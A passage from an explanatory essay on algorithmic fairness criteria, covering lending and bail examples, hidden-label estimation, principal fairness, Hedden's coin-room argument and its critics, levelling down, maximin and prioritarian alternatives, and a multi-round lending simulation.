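In lending, SELLF did slightly better on equality of opportunity than the version of POCAR that had every label, but it made about three fifths less profit than PPO. Both started with 1,000 units, and SELLF's final reward was 1,246, compared with 1,625 for PPO. A variant that refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, which broke the overlap assumption, had a gap of 0.05 and a reward of 1,326.

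SELLF, which is meant to measure the accuracy parity gap when labels are hidden, widened that gap beyond the tolerance in lending. The researchers suggest that it accepted more people to make its predictions reliable, and that some of them defaulted.

The spread between runs was small, about 0.01 in most cases, but the researchers trained each algorithm only once and then ran it ten times, so training again might give different results. Training took 500,000 simulated steps, and the researchers acknowledge that learning by deploying a policy may be infeasible where the stakes are high.

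The proof of the guarantee behind SELLF is also incomplete. It bounds ε only from above, but a pessimistic predictor has a negative ε, which could be far below zero and still satisfy that bound. Applying the same argument to −ε should give the missing lower bound.

### Lenient judges instead of lotteries

A court can hardly choose at random which defendants to release. Arnold and colleagues instead use the fact that New York assigns cases to bail judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. If one judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among those she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers plot the results for 268 judges and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimate that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released.

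Their estimates also break down the 7.9-point gap by whether defendants would commit misconduct. Among those who would, the algorithm recommends release for 65% of white and 49% of Black defendants. Equality of opportunity compares only those who would not, and among them the gap is one to three points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. An auditor who tested only equality of opportunity could have missed the disparity.

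Correcting for hidden outcomes can also improve the predictions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Their corrected algorithm removed the difference and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%. The approach still depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges.

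### Small groups

A measured gap is an estimate even when every label is known. The estimate for equality of opportunity is the noisiest of the three because it uses only qualified people. If we treat our applicants as a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

| Applicants in group 0 | Qualification gap | Accuracy gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
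| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.04 | ±0.06 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.09 | ±0.15 |

A lender with no true opportunity gap would fail the test at a tolerance of 0.05 roughly one time in ten if each group had 1,000 applicants, and about half the time if group 0 had only 100.

Hidden labels make the noise worse. If our lender lends at random to one in fifty people in the lower bands, it gets 16 such borrowers in group 0. One extra repayment among them would raise the estimated number of qualified people by 50 and lower the estimated true positive rate by about four points. When Valdrighi and colleagues trained SELLF without the penalty on large weights, the largest weight rose above 150 in the disadvantaged group but only to about 10 in the other. The estimate is least reliable for the group with the lowest acceptance rate, which is usually the group the test is meant to protect.

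### When the decision changes the outcome

Refusing a loan doesn't change whether the applicant would have repaid it, but a bail decision can change the outcome, because jail may prevent a crime or lead to one. In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) sort defendants into four types by whether they would commit a crime under each decision, and give an example with 500 people in each of two groups.

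| Type | New crime if released? | New crime if detained? | First group: detained | Second group: detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |

Suppose an auditor counts everyone who committed no new crime as qualified. In the first group, the 70 preventable defendants in jail then count as wrongly detained, although jail kept them from committing a crime. The 30 backlash defendants in jail count as correctly detained, although they committed a crime because they were jailed. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a decision-maker can satisfy equality of opportunity by changing who ends up qualified.

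To avoid this, we have to define Y as what would happen under one stated decision. Which decision we choose affects all three gaps, shown here as the first group's average minus the second's.

| Y = 1 means no new crime | Qualification gap | Accuracy gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| If released | −0.06 | 0 | −0.04 |
| If detained | −0.14 | 0 | −0.01 |

If Y records what actually happened, the court's decisions can change the qualification gap even in the current round. Releasing everyone would make the gap −0.06, and detaining everyone would make it −0.14. Qualification parity is independent of the current decision only when Y is defined as the outcome under a stated decision.

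For bail, the stated decision is usually release. Blandin and Kash reach the same label with a broader definition of "qualified" based on counterfactual utilities, which are what each side would get under every available decision. It is good enough for both the defendant and the court if the defendant goes free and commits no new crime, so the safe and backlash defendants are qualified. The court releases 71% of these qualified defendants in the first group and 75% in the second.

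Imai and Jiang's criterion, principal fairness, uses both potential outcomes. It requires the decision to be independent of group membership within each of the four types, on the principle that people whom the decision would affect in the same way should be treated the same. The court in the example satisfies it exactly, detaining 20% of safe, 50% of preventable, 80% of dangerous and 50% of backlash defendants in both groups. The four-point gap among the qualified arises because the first group has proportionally more backlash defendants, whom the court detains more often than safe ones.

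Principal fairness allows a court to detain backlash defendants as long as it detains them at the same rate in both groups. This is strange, because detaining them harms them and causes crimes.

Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and Jiang can estimate the detention rate within each type if the recorded features contain everything the judge used and if detention never causes a crime. The second assumption means there are no backlash defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes using experimental data to test whether giving judges a risk score brings the groups' detention rates closer within each type.

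The types can also show whether favourable treatment helps people. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) applies principal fairness to how pupils are assigned to secondary school tracks. One of the two methods it compares favoured immigrant pupils of every type. This helped pupils of two types, but it led pupils of the third to change tracks.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, object that principal fairness depends on facts about people that the decision-maker cannot know. In their example, surgeons operate on every cancer patient above a fixed severity, and surgery saves the same share of men and women at any given severity. Because the men tend to be more severely ill, the surgeons operate on seven in eight of the men whom surgery would save but only half of the women whom it would save, which violates principal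 fairness.

Plecko and Bareinboim prefer benefit fairness, the criterion our lender already meets. The surgeons meet it too, because they give the same treatment to patients with the same estimated benefit.

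## Is equality between groups the right demand?

If the surgeons in the cancer example are acting fairly, a difference between group rates isn't enough to show unfairness. Philosophers and statisticians have used cases like this to argue against group equality criteria in general, and most of their objections apply to both accuracy parity and equality of opportunity.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines that everyone carries a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other method is likely to predict as well.

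Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 people with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the tosses match the labels exactly, so room A gets 9 heads from the 0.75 coins and 1 from the 0.125 coins, while room B gets 6 from the 0.6 coins and 4 from the 0.4 coins. If heads counts as qualified and a prediction of heads counts as acceptance, the rates are as follows.

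| | Room A | Room B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True negative rate | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Half of each room is qualified, so unequal qualification rates can't explain the gaps. The predictor violates all of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden checks except calibration. Hedden argues that because the predictor is perfectly fair, the criteria it violates can't be necessary for fairness.

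The same reasoning covers qualification parity, which isn't on Hedden's list because it describes the people and not the predictor. If every coin in room A were labeled 0.9 and every coin in room B were labeled 0.2, nobody would blame the predictor for the difference.

Hedden suggests attaching payoffs to the predictions, in reply to the objection that guesses about coins can't treat anyone unfairly because nothing depends on them. If everyone whose coin is predicted to land heads wins a prize, nine of the ten people in room A whose coins land heads win, compared with six of the ten in room B. The other four in room B were unlucky, but the predictor didn't treat them differently because of their room.

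Hedden still allows that a gap between groups can be evidence of unfairness, and distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of how people use it. For example, a bank with a fair predictor might have good reason to set a different cut-off for each group.

The evidence can also be strong. Sorting these forty people at random would produce exactly this arrangement about once in 138 billion tries, and random sorting almost never produces large gaps between groups of a thousand. When our lender's true positive rates differ by 0.28, something other than chance has put the two groups in different credit bands, and the cause is worth investigating.

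### Where the replies disagree with Hedden

The most direct reply is that rooms are not like races or sexes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts writers who test criteria on invented groups with writers who think fairness depends on the history of real ones. Lazar and Stone, who are among the latter, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonable losses for the advantaged group. Nobody has oppressed room B, and nobody could improve the coin predictor, so the case is not a counterexample to their view. They reject the assumption that a requirement of fairness must hold for every imaginable pair of groups.

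Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises another reply, from a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They accept Hedden's argument but doubt that it applies to most machine learning. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't watch one applicant take out a thousand loans, so it has to predict from other people's records. They think the criteria Hedden rejects might still be necessary for such predictions.

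Hedden extends the case to borrowers by giving them calibrated scores and sorting them into rooms at random. But that version assumes that a score of 0.6 is the right probability for the individual who gets it, which is in doubt when the score is an average over other people.

A defender of equalized odds can also question whether a single toss is the right label. If "qualified" instead means carrying a coin that favours heads, the predictor classifies everyone correctly, and the gaps in accuracy and true positive rates disappear. This defence is harder to apply to our lender. Borrowers in its middle band repay 60% of the time, but they may include some who would almost certainly repay and others who almost certainly wouldn't.

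Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, instead modifies equalized odds and predictive parity to compare matched groups, whose members are alike in every relevant respect except group membership, and argues that the two criteria then no longer conflict. In Hedden's example, no coin in room A has the same label as any coin in room B, so there are no pairs to compare, and the predictor violates only the unmatched versions of the criteria.

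Our lender would also look fair after matching. We can match 700 people from each group by credit band, with 200 in the high band, 300 in the middle and 200 in the low. In each matched group, the lender accepts 180 of the 400 qualified people and makes the right decision about 460 of the 700, so the gaps in opportunity and accuracy both disappear. However, the matching leaves out 300 of group 1's best credit risks and 300 of group 0's worst, which also removes the qualification gap.

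Whether this comparison is fair depends on which traits we may match on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that traits such as having studied mathematics are part of what sex is as a social category. If they are right, matching on such traits removes some of the difference we meant to examine.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, paired Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data who had the same sex, age, charge and number of prior convictions. Among people who did not reoffend, the racial gap in wrong higher-risk labels fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. Among reoffenders, the gap in wrong low-risk labels fell from 20 to 6. So the matched traits account for much of the disparity but not all. The matched sample was unusual, though, because half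 of its members had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times.

Eva proposes *base rate tracking*, which requires the groups' average scores to differ in the same way as their qualification rates. The coin predictor passes because the average score is 0.5 in both rooms. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, so any calibrated score passes.

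*Reevaluating COMPAS* reports Eva's argument that a looser form of calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Under this form, a score must mean the same thing in each group but need not be the true probability. Suppose our lender gave its three bands scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Each score would mean the same for both groups, but the average scores would differ by 0.27 when the qualification rates differ by only 0.21. The scores would exaggerate how much riskier group 0 is. Base rate tracking rules this out, but it doesn't justify the criteria that Hedden rejects. Stewart and colleagues also prove that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases.

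Even calibration has its critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that we don't regard ordinary hiring as unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. In a case Hedden describes, the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a 0.1 coin and everyone in room B has a 0.3 coin, so only a predictor that uses the rooms can be calibrated. Hedden would rather drop the ban on using group membership than give up calibration, but many lenders could not legally use group membership.

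### One cut-off, unequal averages

Room B does worse because its coins are all close to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict than room A's. This is an example of what statisticians call *infra-marginality*. A marginal applicant is one who only just gets accepted. According to Hedden, Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that a fair rule treats marginal cases the same in every group. Our lender does this by using one cut-off for everyone. But a group's average also includes people far above and far below the cut-off, so it changes with the spread of risk even if the cut-off stays the same.

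The effect can be large. Throughout the table, group 0 has a qualification rate of 0.46 and the lender accepts only the high band. Only the distribution of group 0's members across the bands changes.

| High, middle and low band | True positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 371, 0 and 629 people | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 200, 300 and 500 people | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 0, 650 and 350 people | 0 | 0.54 |

Group 1's figures are 0.67 and 0.73. The same rule can therefore favour group 0 on both measures or exclude all of group 0's qualified members. Legislators have nonetheless tried to require equal rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a failed Idaho bill that sought equal error rates across groups from pretrial risk assessments.

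But explaining a gap doesn't make it harmless, and the lender still refuses qualified members of group 0 far more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness", in which disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have trouble showing it.

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) observes that algorithms predict bad outcomes far more often for disadvantaged groups, even though the predictions may be equally accurate for everyone. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) draw on Eidelson in *The Long Arc of Fairness* to argue that even error-free decisions can be unfair if the groups were unequal to begin with.

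How much a group's average matters also depends on the decision's consequences. A higher rate of false alarms burdens Black prisoners if it keeps them in jail, but not if it gets them helpful services. Long, also discussed in the encyclopedia, would set different thresholds for groups that suffer differently from the same mistake.

Infra-marginality is a good defence against the accusation that a lender holds group 0 to a higher standard, but it doesn't do as well at justifying the overall result, which may call for a remedy outside the bank. Hedden compares this to charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour. The charge falls hardest on poorer commuters, but the city need not exempt them if it can keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. That works only if the tax cut happens. Our lender can't cut taxes, so the applicants it rejects get no help from such a reform unless someone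 else enacts it.

### Equality with nobody better off

The cheapest way for our lender to reach equality of opportunity is to refuse about 209 good risks in group 1, which doesn't help group 0. In political philosophy, the objection that equality can require such losses is called the *levelling-down objection*. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give a more extreme example in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

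Some egalitarians accept this consequence. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi cite Cohen and Temkin, who think that equality best describes justice even when it means levelling down, but that other values may outweigh justice. On that view, the 209 refusals make the outcome more just but worse overall. The position is coherent, but it gives a regulator little reason to demand the refusals.

Baumann and colleagues set out three alternatives to equality:

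- *Maximin* selects the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest expected utility.
- *Prioritarianism* selects the policy with the highest value of k × (the worst-off group's average) + (the other group's average), where k is greater than 1.
- *Sufficientarianism* requires every group's average to reach some minimum and permits any inequality above it.

We can apply these to the lender's own policy and to its two ways of reaching equality of opportunity. The table uses two utilities because the answer depends on the utility. In the first three rows, only qualified people count, and a loan is worth 1. In the last three rows, everyone counts, and a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −2 to one who defaults. A refusal is always worth 0, and k is 2.

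| Utility | Policy | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance if qualified | The lender's own | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.45 |
| Acceptance if qualified | Refuse 209 in group 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Acceptance if qualified | Accept 215 in group 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Default costs 2 | The lender's own | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Default costs 2 | Refuse 209 in group 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
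| Default costs 2 | Accept 215 in group 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

If only acceptance matters, the 215 extra loans are the best option under both maximin and prioritarianism, and the only one that meets a minimum of 0.5. Equality alone gives no reason to choose them over the refusals.

If defaults do serious harm, the extra loans make group 0 worse off, because a middle-band loan is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 to the borrower. The refusals now leave the smallest gap. They tie with the lender's own policy under maximin, which doesn't count the better-off group's losses, and both policies meet a minimum of 0.12. The lender's own policy has the highest priority score. The refusals have the lowest score when k = 2, because group 1 loses so much, but the extra loans have the lowest when k is above about 3.4.

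The extra loans help group 0 as long as a default costs the borrower less than 1.5. The refusals never do better than the lender's own policy under maximin, prioritarianism or a minimum, whatever a default costs the borrower.

But maximin is harder to apply than equality. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi point out that we can check equality, or a minimum, from the actual results, but to check maximin we have to compare the policy with the other feasible ones. If only acceptance matters, maximin requires the lender to accept everyone, so someone has to decide how large a loss counts as feasible. If a default costs 2, the lender's own policy is already the best for each group, like the hospital's rule in the drug example, so it satisfies both maximin and prioritarianism.

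### Fair decisions and a just distribution

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi also doubt that group criteria express theories of justice. Most such theories are about what each individual should have, such as an equal share or enough. If everyone had exactly what they should, there would be nothing left to test. Real systems always fall short, so we can ask how close individuals come to the ideal and whether the shortfalls affect one group more than another. On this account, group fairness criteria address only the second question. The three authors call this approach *approximate justice*.

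Which criterion fits depends on how loans should ideally be distributed. If they should go to exactly the people who would repay, the shortfall is the qualified people whom the lender refuses. Equality of opportunity compares the share of qualified people refused in each group. If everyone should instead have an equal share of the 700 loans, or 0.35 each, group 1 is on average 0.15 above that level and group 0 is 0.15 below it, so the demographic parity gap is 0.30.

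Asking both questions also shows what is wrong with levelling down. If loans should go to exactly those who would repay, the lender's own policy makes 570 mistakes. The 209 refusals raise this to 737, while the 215 extra loans lower it to 527. Both changes close the gap between groups, but the refusals move individual decisions further from the ideal. Approximate justice doesn't specify how to weigh equality between groups against closeness to the ideal, so it doesn't settle hard cases in which one improves and the other worsens.

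Closing a gap in decisions may also do little for the distribution of welfare. Patty and Penn show in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) that statistical notions of fairness are theoretically disconnected from notions based on welfare. Kasy argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (2024) that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change welfare between and within groups. In our example, all 215 extra loans go to group 0's middle band, and its 500 poorest risks get none.

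Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, start from the view that only outcomes matter morally. In their formula for judging policies, the best policy maximises the expected value of

v(s₁) + γv(s₂) + γ²v(s₃) + …,

where sₜ is the state of the world after t steps, v is its value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The sum covers everyone the policy affects, including the bank's employees, and it has no separate term for fairness between groups.

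Card and Smith contrast this with moral theories that forbid certain actions whatever the results. They describe such theories as constraints on the choice of policy, and note that critics ask what justifies the particular constraints. A requirement that |Δ| ≤ ω is also a constraint on the choice of policy, so the same question applies to it.

Whether the extra loans are worthwhile for group 0 can depend on γ, the weight on the future. If a default lowers utility by 2 units, the 215 extra loans lower group 0's utility by about 43 units now. If acceptance helps people become qualified, as in the earlier model, the loans also produce about 30 more qualified people in the next round. Suppose being qualified is worth 2 units to a person, and ignore the lender's losses and all later rounds. The loans are worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.71. If acceptance reduces motivation instead, they aren't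 worthwhile at any γ.

Card and Smith acknowledge that nobody can measure well-being in a way that allows reliable comparisons between people, that a simple total ignores how unequally well-being is spread, and that the long-run effects of a lending rule are very hard to predict. They conclude that any way of valuing outcomes will be politically contested. Their approach is therefore more useful as a critique than as a practical test, since an auditor can at least estimate a true positive rate but cannot estimate the long-run value of the world. However, the auditor has already made some of the same contested judgements in choosing U and C.

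### Parity, maximin and total wealth over many rounds

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, compared these aims by simulating lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women. In the simulation, the men start out ahead, and borrowers who repay become wealthier. Wealthier groups apply more often, and approvals encourage further applications.

The researchers trained the lender to pursue profit and one of three other aims: a smaller gap between men and women, a better result for the worse-off group, or a higher total for both. They applied each aim once to true positive rates and once to average wealth. The table shows the results for an algorithm that accounts for how applicants react to its decisions.

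| Aim besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Smaller gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Maximin for true positive rates | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Higher total of true positive rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| Smaller gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Maximin for wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
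| Higher total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

Equality of opportunity hardly changed the final distribution. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, and after that the constraint had no effect. But men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. When the lender targeted true positive rates in any of the three ways, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. When it targeted the wealth gap, nearly everyone got a loan, and the lender still earned about two thirds of the maximum profit.

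Maximin for wealth looks much worse by comparison. Women gained ten times as much as men and finished about 3,080 ahead. This is odd because a lender that follows maximin should start helping men once women are ahead. Palit and colleagues explain that the maximin target doesn't respond to changes in the better-off group, which gives the algorithm a one-sided signal to learn from, so the fault may lie in the training rather than the principle. The three measures in the table also suit a lender that targets gaps, whereas a supporter of maximin would want to know how wealthy the poorer group became.

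Some of the other rankings are unreliable. The standard deviation of the wealth gap over ten runs was above 1,000 for maximin applied to true positive rates and for both versions of the higher total.

The model also assumes that a default leaves the borrower no poorer, so nobody's wealth ever falls. The most the lender can do to men is slow their gains, and a loan to a woman who won't repay does her no harm. If defaults harm borrowers as much as they do in the last three rows of the earlier table, lending more widely to close the wealth gap could leave the poorer group worse off.
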